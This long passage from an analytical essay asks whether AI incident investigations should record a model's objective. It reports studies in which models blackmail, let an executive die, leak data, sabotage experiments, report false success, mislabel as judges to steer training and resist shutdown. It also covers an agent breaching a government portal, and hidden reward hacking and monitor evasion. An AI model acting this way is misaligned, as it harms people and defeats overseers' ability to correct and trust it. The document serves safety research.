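The office scenario comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published in June 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model handled email for a fictional company, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary of the study, the model then learned from the emails that the company was adopting a "global perspective" and was about to replace the model, and that the executive in charge was hiding an extramarital affair.

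The researchers also discouraged milder responses. In some versions, other employees had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind (Salib, 2025, *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*). According to Fortune (2025), the model's only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail.

Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 percent, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The researchers then tested the two pressures on the model separately.

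| What the model faced | What happened |
|---|---|
| A conflict with the company's goals, and replacement | The leading models of five companies blackmailed the executive in 79 to 96 percent of runs |
| A conflict with the company's goals, but no threat to the model | All 16 models sometimes leaked confidential plans to a competitor, from 4 percent of runs (Claude Sonnet 3.7) to 99 or 100 percent (GPT-4.1 and the Gemini models) |
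| Replacement by a model with the same goals | Models still misbehaved at high rates |
| Neither | No blackmail, and one leak by Llama 4 Maverick in 100 samples |

In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that the researchers called this situation "highly improbable". DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the call in 94 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65 percent, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

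By Johnston's test, the choice of model mattered. Using Claude Sonnet 3.7 instead of DeepSeek-R1 would have saved the executive without any change to the emails, the tools or the threat of replacement. A STAMP analyst could correctly list that threat under "pressures", one of Stringfellow's nine factors, but this would not explain why Sonnet 3.7 acted safely under the same pressure.

Which models behaved worse also depended on the scenario. Opus 4 blackmailed more often than DeepSeek-R1 but was less likely to let the executive die.

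The leaks are weaker evidence of a divergent objective than they appear. The researchers had told the models to serve American interests, and the fictional company then changed direction. An analyst could describe this as a conflict between two sets of instructions, which STAMP already covers. The scenario in which a model faces replacement by one with the same goals is a better test, because nobody had told the models to preserve themselves. But Opus 4 wrote that being wiped would stop it from advancing its "mandate", so it may have been trying to stay in operation in order to do its assigned job.

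The near-zero control results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, explain why in *Propensity Inference* (2026). Suppose a model behaves well in a scenario that contains a threat, and researchers adjust the details until it misbehaves. They then remove the threat, and it behaves well again. The threat may have caused the misbehaviour, but if the adjusted scenario only just produced it, almost any other change might also have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis, and they point out that Anthropic's team had listed adjustments of this kind.

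### What newer models do

Few of the newest models now misbehave in the original scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat two of them in June 2026 to test a prompting method meant to improve ethical reasoning. Every model refused to leak the company's files. In the blackmail scenario, some answers were cut off before the model finished deliberating, but they read like refusals in progress. The researchers concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. The 2025 study was widely publicised, so later models might have learned to handle that particular story without changing much in other ways.

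Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, so they wrote new scenarios for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the successor to the 2025 study. In one, an AI agent at a research laboratory has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to withdraw its consent, and the project leader has overruled it. In the agent's role, Gemini 3.1 Pro swapped a data file for one full of zeros, so that the experiment appeared to run normally but did nothing. It then reported success, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked directly.

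In another scenario, the founder of a failing startup wants to hide from his investors a $35,000 payment to himself, and asks the agent to tidy up the records. The table gives results for six of the models, each run 20 times.

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Openly interfered with it without permission | Altered records in a way that could hide the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
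| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

Grok 4.3 rarely interfered with the experiment but nearly always altered the records, whereas Sonnet 4.6 interfered in more than half its runs and never altered the records. A model that usually does what its user asks would look safe in the laboratory scenario and dangerous in the startup scenario, so neither alone would be enough to judge it.

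Lynch and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank models, because twenty runs are too few and they had refined each scenario against particular models. A low score may only mean that nobody found a version of the scenario that would have made that model misbehave.

Individual models were inconsistent too. In some runs GPT-5.5 helped the founder hide the payment, and in another it refused to send the misleading notice. In yet another it passed information to the company's lawyer, then warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. An accident investigator usually starts with a record of one event, which would not show whether the controller normally behaved that way, but repeated runs could.

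Some evidence suggests that differences between models carry over from one kind of behaviour to another. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compares 24 models on 37 kinds of behaviour. A single factor accounted for 60.2 percent of the variation in their scores, and the next largest for 7.8 percent, so a model that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on most others. Self-preservation was the exception, which weakens the case for using the blackmail scenario as a general test of character. More capable models also tended to score better on the main factor, so the factor may partly reflect skill at working out what a situation calls for.

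### Changing one sentence

Lynch and colleagues get their best evidence of an objective from a much simpler experiment. AI companies use language models as judges to label the behaviour of other models. In this experiment, the judge read a transcript in which a Claude model had refused an instruction, such as helping to maintain a mass surveillance system. The judge had to label whether the model in the transcript had complied with its operator. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

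The researchers kept the transcripts and the question the same and changed only what they told the judge about how its labels would be used. In the standard version, the company would train future models not to behave as in transcripts labelled non-compliant, so an accurate label would help to train refusals away. In the reversed version, the company would train them not to behave as in transcripts labelled compliant.

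Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of 90 judgements in the standard version, but in 3.3 percent in the reversed version. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of judgements in the standard version, 16.7 percent in the reversed version, and 27.8 percent when the researchers left out the consequence. Some judges seem to have stretched the meaning of "compliant" even when no consequence was stated, so not every wrong label came from a concern about training.

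A judge whose only objective was accurate labelling would have given the same answers in both versions. In several written deliberations, the judges recognised that the model had refused but labelled it compliant because of what the training would do, so lack of information does not explain the difference either. In STAMP's terms, the process model was accurate, and the controller chose the wrong action for its effect. The judges resemble the indifferent controller in the chemical plant example more than the misinformed one, although they were protecting a refusal that many people would approve of.

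The effect varied by model. In the standard version, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1 percent of judgements and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1 percent. This does not mean they are more reliable judges in general, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important and did not search equally hard for subjects that might sway the other models.

When the researchers added a stricter definition of compliance to the instructions, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels in the standard version fell from 85.6 to 6.7 percent. An analyst who knew nothing about objectives might well have recommended the same change. But Mythos Preview then failed to return a valid label in 75.6 percent of cases, mostly because it refused to choose one. In a separate test, the researchers kept the original definition and added an option to decline, and Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong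 label in 16.7 percent of judgements.

### Which parts of the situation matter

Järviniemi and colleagues set out to measure the effects of context more systematically. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would not approve of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the AI down. They then varied 12 features of each situation independently and at random, as far as the scenarios allowed. With 23 models, this gave them 628,653 samples. Their basic statistical model is

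log(odds of an unapproved action) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

The odds are the chance that the model takes the action divided by the chance that it does not. The number b is the baseline for a given model in a given workplace, and each c is the effect of one feature of the situation. Odds put rare and common behaviour on the same scale. Doubling them takes a rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, and a rate of 33 percent to about 50 percent. The permissive instructions in the earlier experiment multiplied Ministral's odds of blackmail by about 10 and Gemma's by about 4.

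Six of the features were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent working out how to get what it wanted. They included threats to the AI, human oversight, and whether the action would succeed. The others included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The two groups explained behaviour about equally well. Giving the model a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with the humans' goals, increased unapproved behaviour in 92 percent of the cases where either had a clear effect. Explicit instructions not to do things humans would disapprove of also had one of the largest effects.

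Some features affected different companies' models differently. More irrelevant text increased unapproved behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, and barely changed it in Google's. Testing one company's model could therefore mislead an engineer about how another's would respond to a busier inbox.

Whether the action would work made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. This seems to conflict with the labelling experiment, where the stated consequence made a very large difference. The results may differ because the judges read a plain statement of what would happen to their labels, whereas the workplace scenarios often gave only hints about whether an action would succeed. The labelling experiment also used topics that its researchers expected Claude models to care about. Neither result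 is enough to conclude that AI systems in general choose actions for their effects.

The researchers call the behaviour "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because "misaligned" would imply that the model had different values from people. In a scenario about buying computer chips, a conflict of goals made recent Claude models far more likely not to send an urgent email the user had asked for. The researchers found in the transcripts that the models had often stopped to ask for clarification, which an assistant with good aims might also do.

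### Whether anyone can observe an objective

Leveson was cautious about goals because investigators cannot observe them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested how far this holds for an AI system. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automatic scorer that rated its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. For instance, the model would add chocolate to unsuitable recipes because it had learned that the scorer favoured this. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective.

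Three of the four teams found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data and analysing the network's internal workings. The team that failed could only converse with the model. Whether an objective is hidden therefore depends partly on what investigators are allowed to see. However, the teams had an advantage over accident investigators, because the researchers had planted an objective for them to find. After a real accident, there may be no divergent objective, or a less distinct one.

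The written reasoning of AI systems is another source of evidence. Before sabotaging the experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." Investigators rarely have such direct evidence of a person's intent. In the Germanwings case, BEA had to work from breathing sounds and altitude settings. But a model's written reasoning may not match what produced its behaviour, so Lynch and colleagues treat it with caution.

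Training can also make the reasoning less informative. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote about it in its reasoning. When they penalised it for writing about cheating, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. Leveson's warning that people who expect punishment say less may therefore apply to AI systems too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

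### Models that suspect a test

AI systems may behave differently when they notice they are in an experiment. In the 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers asked models to consider whether they were in a test, and the models misbehaved less in runs where they suspected they were. Among the models whose reasoning Järviniemi and colleagues could consistently read, the Claude 4.5 models most often voiced this suspicion.

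Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose to about 7 percent when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. That is still far below the 96 percent for Claude Opus 4, so suspicion of being tested does not seem to account for most of the improvement. It may account for the difference between 7 percent and zero, although suppressing that activity could also affect the model's behaviour in other ways.

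AI models do not always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8.

This complicates the substitution test. If two models receive the same emails but only one takes them for a drill, the models have different beliefs about their situation. A difference in behaviour might then come from their process models rather than their objectives. As with the chemical plant, an investigator needs to know what each model believed before concluding anything about its objective.

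### Reading intentions into thin evidence

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, who are also at AISI, think researchers have been too quick to see intentions in AI systems. They compare this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence of language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted the signs made by another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right answers.

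Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues objectives its developers did not intend. They argue that this research relies on anecdotes, has weak or missing controls, lacks a clear theory, and uses words such as "willing" and "pretending". They criticise the blackmail scenario for ruling out other ways of reaching the goal and putting strong pressure on the model.

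They also think a menacing story can make ordinary confusion look sinister. Suppose somebody tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered between them. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down might be confused in the same way.

Some later research answers parts of this criticism. Järviniemi and colleagues, who cite it as an influence, registered their questions in advance and tested changes to their scenarios on randomly chosen models and situations. They acknowledge that they did not specify what the models believed or were trying to achieve, and that their results are not direct evidence about scheming. The labelling experiment has a clear control, since the correct answer stays the same while the stated consequence changes, but it covers only a narrow kind of behaviour.

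Salib answers the charge that the blackmail scenario was contrived by saying that AI systems will often have limited options in the real world, for example when a company replaces one model with another. Companies do that all the time, but the outgoing model rarely also holds a damaging secret about the person in charge. A better reply is that agents have since misbehaved outside such experiments. Lynch and colleagues describe one that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and AISI refers to other recent incidents, including one during its own testing. These incidents show that the danger is real, but not what the agents were trying to achieve.

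The objection to mental language is easier to answer, because an analyst can record a system's objective without claiming that the system has a guilty mind. Salib similarly calls the models' actions purposeful "in the behaviorist sense of the word".

A harder objection, from Summerfield and colleagues, is that a language model may be like an actor. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly does not want to hurt anybody, and will not necessarily behave like a gangster after the show. If a blackmailing model is only playing the part the emails suggest, its objective comes from the context and may vanish when the context changes.

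But a threat sent from a real email account is real even if the model that sent it was playing a part. The scenario also doesn't fully determine which part a model plays. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 were given the same scenario about the trapped executive, and only one of them ever cancelled the rescue. Something about the models themselves, presumably including their training, affects which parts they play.

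The evidence therefore suggests that models have different dispositions, which particular contexts trigger. It doesn't show that each model pursues one fixed objective everywhere. An analyst recording a model's tendency should also record what triggers it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the entry might be that it often labels refusals as compliance when it has read that accurate labels will train refusals away, and rarely does so when it has read the opposite. An engineer could check that entry by rerunning the experiment and changing the sentence about how the labels will affect training.

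## Tracing a divergent objective back to training and deployment

If an investigation finds that an operator was incompetent, Leveson wants to know why the organisation hired that person and kept them in the job. A defender of the systemic view can likewise ask why developers trained an AI controller with a divergent objective, why it passed its tests, and why somebody put it in charge. The defender can accept that two models behave differently in the same situation, because the causes of that difference lie in how companies built and chose the models. On this view, a divergent objective is another bad outcome that a control structure should have prevented, so STAMP doesn't need a separate category for it.

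### Why an unsuitable controller got the job

STAMP can address these questions because Leveson's safety control structure has one branch for designing a system and another for operating it. The insulin algorithm is a controller in operation, but during development it is the controlled process, and the engineers who train it are the controllers. They control it by choosing the score, the training data and the instructions, and they get feedback from test results.

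Suppose the algorithm gave a dangerous overdose because it had learned to prioritise avoiding high blood sugar above almost everything else. An analyst might find that the score penalised high readings heavily and low readings lightly. The tests might have used simulated patients who never skipped a meal, so the engineers saw few dangerous lows and believed the algorithm was cautious. The hospital might have let it run overnight without a nurse because the company had called the tests thorough. These are ordinary STAMP findings about missing feedback and false process models, and each suggests a remedy without requiring anyone to blame the algorithm.

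The answers can also point to different people. If no existing test could have revealed the objective, the company needs better tests. If a test did reveal it and a manager with a deadline released the algorithm anyway, more testing would achieve little, and the analyst should find out who had the authority to refuse the release.

This defence is stronger for machines than for people, because a developer shapes a model's dispositions far more than an airline shapes its pilots' aims. The developer can also keep records of how it did so.

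### Training as context

While learning to raise its score, a model may pick up habits its developers did not want. One is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

According to *School of Reward Hacks*, cited in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models that learn to exploit harmless tasks can go on to misbehave in other ways. This makes reward hacking a bigger problem than it would be if it stayed within the tasks where the model learned it. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where narrow training produces broader bad behaviour.

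Another of the cited papers, *Inoculation Prompting*, reports that instructing a model to misbehave during training improves its behaviour in later tests. A plausible explanation is that a model told to cheat is still following instructions, while one that cheats against its instructions is practising disobedience. The two might learn different things even if their answers and scores are identical.

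This supports the defence, because people choose a training instruction and can change it. An analyst can record it as part of the context in which the model learned, much as one would record a pilot's training. But an investigator who looked only at the model's instructions on the day of an accident would miss it.

The improvement may also be less complete than it looks. A model might learn to misbehave only when it sees the instruction, and removing the instruction would then hide the habit without removing it. The title of a 2026 article by Riché and a co-author, *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, refers to this problem. *Conditional misalignment* warns more generally that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind "contextual triggers", features of a situation that bring out the bad behaviour. Developers could therefore correct a model, test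 it, see good behaviour and release it with the disposition intact. Investigators asking why a model passed its tests should find out whether any of those tests resembled its training conditions.

### The steps of CAST

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson divides CAST into nine steps. The analyst first identifies the system and the hazard, then the safety constraints, and then documents the control structure that should have enforced them. The next two steps cover the immediate events and the loss at the physical level. The analyst then works up through the control structure, asking why each level allowed the inadequate control below it. Two further steps cover coordination between controllers and changes over time, such as a gradual weakening of the controls. The last step is to make recommendations. Analysts can change the order and work on several steps at once.

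An incident in Australia shows how far these steps can be followed when the controller is an AI agent. In June 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The public evidence is mainly statements by OpenAI and ministers, and almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

### The Medicare breach

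The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on the tabled documents, puts the breach at around four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian eastern time. The agent first tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

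The portal had a technical flaw. OpenAI later told the agency that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the agent also reached three other systems.

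The harm was small, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. For CAST, the harm matters less than the hazard, which was that an AI agent could operate inside a computer system without the owner's permission. Nobody has published a list of the safety constraints that should have prevented this, but an analyst could derive the ones below.

| Controller | Constraint | What it knew | What the public record leaves open |
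|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Do not enter a system without its owner's permission | It had a research task and had just failed to get data from another agency | Its exact instructions, whether it recognised that access was forbidden, and what objective it was pursuing |
| The OpenAI staff responsible for the agent | Do not let an agent reach outside systems unless limits on it are in place | They were using an internal model without the usual public safeguards | What tests it had passed, who approved its internet access, and whether anyone was watching |
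| OpenAI's security team | Detect a breach quickly and warn the owner | It had documented the incident by 12 August | When it first noticed, and why the warning took another four weeks |
| Services Australia | Stop outsiders running instructions on its servers, and act on warnings | It saw OpenAI's email on 11 September and confirmed the flaw on 15 September | Whether it could have noticed the access in June |
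| The Australian government | Make sure that developers report such incidents in time | The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email | The review's findings about existing arrangements |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". This suggests that the research task was one of those runs and not work for a customer, though this is not explicit in the timeline. OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42 am to an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday, in a daily sweep of the inbox, and began initial validation after the weekend.

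An analyst who wanted faster warnings should look first at OpenAI, which emailed the agency 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before its security team documented the incident, and another 29 before the team sent the email. The warning then took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute, which was a coordination problem but a small part of the total delay.

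Even an instant warning to the government would probably have come too late to prevent the breach, since the agent seems to have needed only about an hour. But it could have let Services Australia fix the flaw in June instead of September. Preventing the breach would have required a limit on what the agent could reach, a monitor that could stop it in time, a portal without the flaw, or an agent that did not try to get in.

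### Where the inquiry stopped

Nobody has explained publicly why the agent tried. The *Terms of Reference* for the government's review, issued by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), describes a non-public model "undertaking mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". The word "mis-aligned" classifies the behaviour without identifying an objective. Ministers called the agent "rogue", which adds a judgement but no information. OpenAI has said the incident was unintentional, according to Reuters as cited by Bot Mutiny, but that concerns the company's intent and leaves the agent's objective open.

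The agent's attempt on another agency just before the breach is some evidence that the breach was more than a single stray command. It is not enough to establish whether the agent recognised a prohibition and ignored it, or both times misunderstood what it was allowed to do. A careful CAST report would leave the entry blank and list the records that might fill it, such as the agent's instructions, its logs and the scores used in its training.

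The official review was not set up to obtain those records. Its terms of reference cover incident reporting, coordination within government, the obligations of AI companies, the adequacy of the law, and the security of government networks. These are reasonable subjects for a government preparing for the next incident, but they do not include how OpenAI trained, tested or approved this model. Leveson complains that investigators stop at a convenient place, often the operator. This review stopped at the limits of the government's own responsibilities, which left most of the development branch unexamined. The systemic view would have stronger support if somebody had also asked systemic questions about development.

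The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and released them on 10 November without the full report. Recommendation 3 asks it to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government also plans a safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. Independent checks come closest to addressing the missing question, because an outside tester might discover what a model tends to do before a company connects it to the internet. The Australian Computer Society asked where the people able to do this work would come from.

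Two other recommendations may work against each other. Recommendation 4 suggests protections for developers who report incidents and near misses. Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. OpenAI found this breach by searching its own records, and a company that fears prosecution may search less thoroughly, a problem Leveson would recognise. But OpenAI was slow to disclose the breach even without such an offence. Much would depend on whether the law treated companies that reported early more leniently.

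An analyst could add recommendations for OpenAI that don't depend on a theory of the agent's objective. The company could have a named person approve internet access for each internal model, restrict the sites an agent can reach, monitor its requests while it works, and keep a list of government contacts who answer at any hour. OpenAI may have done some of this already. It apologised on 29 September, and The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the company would set up an Australian task force to prevent future attacks.

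### What three systems methods found

Carlucci and colleagues searched for weaknesses of this kind in their June 2026 study, three months before the Australian government revealed the breach. They studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company, so it differs from OpenAI's research agent. They looked for ways the company could become unable to limit, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed the company already had substantial safeguards, including access limits, logs, automated monitoring and human code review.

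The first method was STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which checks a plan for gaps before anyone examines the working system. AI companies don't publish a single plan, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from safety frameworks, other company documents and regulations. They found about 50 points where it was incomplete or inconsistent. In one pattern, the documents describe what enforces the rules for four safeguards but not who writes those rules. The safeguards are access control, a list of permitted commands, automated tests and sandboxing, which confines the agent to a restricted environment. Because reviewers check one code change at a time, exceptions to the rules could accumulate without anyone being responsible for the total.

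They used STPA to examine what could go wrong with the controls in use. In one scenario, the safety team shuts down an agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team may have recognised the danger but needed approval to act, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue. Nothing has broken in either case. OpenAI's weeks of delay after the Medicare breach were a slower version of the same problem.

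Analysts use FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) to look for problems that can develop even when every control works as designed. They divide the work into functions, such as generating code or monitoring the agent, and trace how normal variation in one affects the others. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns.

- Pressure to work faster loosens several safeguards at once. Permission exceptions pile up, staff remove monitoring rules that have not caught anything, and reviewers face more code in the same hours.
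- The company switches to a new model overnight, but its monitoring remains tuned to the old one.
- Code written by the agent gradually fills the company's codebase, including the tests, so the agent's own habits help define what counts as normal.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

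Tests of the model alone could easily miss all of these. An evaluation might measure a new model's capability without showing that the monitoring thresholds are months out of date. It might also show that the model's explanations are usually accurate, but not how much a reviewer relies on them. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that capability, alignment and propensity tests would not have revealed any of their findings. This is plausible because the findings concern how an organisation uses a model, but they inferred it from the type of finding and did not run such tests for comparison.

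The paper also does not show that these problems occur at any particular company. FRAM is meant for observing work as people really do it, but the paper's analysis used only public descriptions. Some of the scenarios came from language models, and the results are not ranked by likelihood or severity. The paper presents them as candidates for a company to check against its own records.

FRAM assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues state that an agent strategically adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. CAST's assumption of good intentions is similar and fails for the same kind of controller. None of the four patterns depends on such an agent, so they remain useful warnings, but FRAM would be a poor guide to how an agent might exploit the loosened safeguards.

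### Where the defence falls short

An analyst asks Leveson's question about hiring after finding that the operator was incompetent. Similarly, an analyst can ask why a company released a model with "this objective" only after someone has said what the objective is. Otherwise, the question becomes why the company released the model at all, which is too broad to direct an investigation.

Explaining where an objective came from does not show what the objective is. Suppose investigators establish that the insulin company never had its training score checked, tested the algorithm only on simulated adults, and released it early to meet a deadline. All this could be true whether the algorithm had learned to avoid high blood sugar above all else or to set off as few alarms as possible. The first objective would put patients at risk of overdoses, while the second might hold their blood sugar just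 under the alarm level for months, doing slower damage. A doctor deciding which patients to call in that week would need to know which objective the algorithm had learned.

Timing is also a problem, because training may be over before anybody uses the model. If the insulin company corrects its score and improves its tests, its next algorithm may be safer, but the copies already in use will behave as before. The model also keeps its disposition wherever it is used, so Services Australia can repair its own portal without protecting another agency from the same agent.

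A systemic analyst can accept both points and add a recommendation to withdraw, retrain or restrict the existing copies. The analyst can also reply, with good reason, that developers can't change an objective directly. They can only alter the training, the model's permissions and human oversight, all of which are already in the control structure. If every remedy is a change to one of these, recording the objective separately might seem to add little.

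The reply is right about permissions in an emergency. OpenAI could block an agent's access to government servers within minutes, and the block would work whether the agent had misunderstood the rules or ignored them.

The reply is much weaker as advice on training. If an agent enters a closed system because it can't tell public data from private data, its developers should teach it the difference. If it can tell but has learned that finishing the task earns a higher score than staying out, they should change the scoring, since better knowledge of the boundary might not stop it. If it behaves well except when something triggers the old habit, they need to find the trigger before they can trust a successful test. The evidence on the Medicare breach does not favour any of these explanations, and there may be others. OpenAI would need to adjust the training differently for each, and a correction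 chosen for the wrong explanation could leave the behaviour in place.

The same uncertainty affects how long the restrictions should last. An internet research agent that can reach only a short list of approved sites is safer but less useful, so its developers will eventually want to relax the limits. To decide when that is safe, they need to know whether the agent would still try to get in.

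## What an analysis loses without objectives and how they could be added

Several jobs become harder if the accident report has no entry for the agent's objective, including deciding when to relax the agent's limits. A systemic analyst has an answer in each case, though some answers are better than others. Adding objectives is also risky, because an investigator who can cite a hidden goal may stop looking for other causes.

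### Predicting behaviour in a new situation

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that recommends things to watch. Each user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the algorithm receives this preference as input. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. Users watch anything that is addictive or matches their preference. The algorithm scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise, so it gets the same score by matching preferences or by showing everyone addictive content.

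Suppose the algorithm has always matched preferences, and the company then launches it among new users whose tastes it cannot yet predict. Guessing between comedy and drama would score 0.5 on average, while addictive content would still score 1. An algorithm that pursues viewing time, and can adapt, will switch to addictive content, while one that aims to give people what they like will keep guessing. The two could have behaved identically until the launch, so an analyst who had recorded only what the algorithm did would have no reason to expect the switch.

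An STPA analyst could reply that a launch among new users calls for a new analysis, which would list showing addictive content as unsafe whatever the algorithm's objective, and the company could then ban it. That is a good answer for any danger somebody has thought of. Knowing that the algorithm's objective is viewing time would also help the analyst think of other dangers, such as frightening people into watching.

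### Better information or retraining

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials in which 13 models were given a simple task. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a mechanism that was about to shut them down so that they could finish the task. An engineer who saw this in a working system would have to decide whether to rewrite the instructions or retrain the model.

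Rewriting the instructions seems to have been enough to stop Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined the model's reasoning in a test environment built by Palisade Research and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance vanished when the instructions stated that allowing the shutdown took priority. Palisade had tried increasingly firm wordings on OpenAI's reasoning models, up to one that put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction". According to its post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not always end it.

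The engineer could try the easier remedy first, rewording the instruction, and see whether it works without any theory of what the model is pursuing. This is sensible in a laboratory, where a failed attempt does little harm, but in a chemical plant the first sign that the new wording had failed might be an accident. The new wording also covers only shutdown. If the model tends to put finishing its task ahead of other instructions, it may exceed a spending limit too, and an engineer who had recorded that tendency would know to check.

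### One cause behind many incidents

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, use the update to illustrate how a problem in development can cause a whole class of incidents. A clinic, a bank and a school might each investigate a bad decision that the model had endorsed. The clinic might find that a doctor had asked a vague question, the bank that nobody had made a second check, and the school that its staff had no training. All three findings could be correct without anyone noticing that the model tended to agree with whoever was asking.

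Ezell and colleagues recommend including the model's version number in every incident report. This could link the three cases without mentioning objectives, but a popular model will appear in many reports, most of which have little else in common. Even similar accidents can have different causes. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. To group reports by cause, somebody has to propose what the model was tending to do and check whether each report fits. For GPT-4o, a reasonable first proposal would be "seeks the user's approval".

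*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes analysing one incident from finding patterns across many, and describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent". Existing public incident databases rely on published or volunteered information, which usually leaves out what the model was told and how it reasoned.

### Controllers that adapt

Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021), in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, applied STPA to a busy port in the Netherlands. When a container terminal closes, trucks queuing outside it can block the road to other terminals. Managers use signs to divert drivers to a holding area, but many drivers ignore the signs and head for the closed terminal. The road layout prevents managers from forcing them into the holding area.

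Phillips and colleagues point out that the managers may assume drivers want to follow the diversions when they deliver, while the drivers may simply want to deliver as soon as possible. If so, they will look for ways around any new restriction, such as asking colleagues for a workaround or driving on to see how close they can get. Another sign might achieve little, and it would probably work better to show drivers that waiting in the holding area is the quickest way into the terminal once it reopens. These motives are plausible guesses, since the team had interviewed two representatives of the port's management but no drivers.

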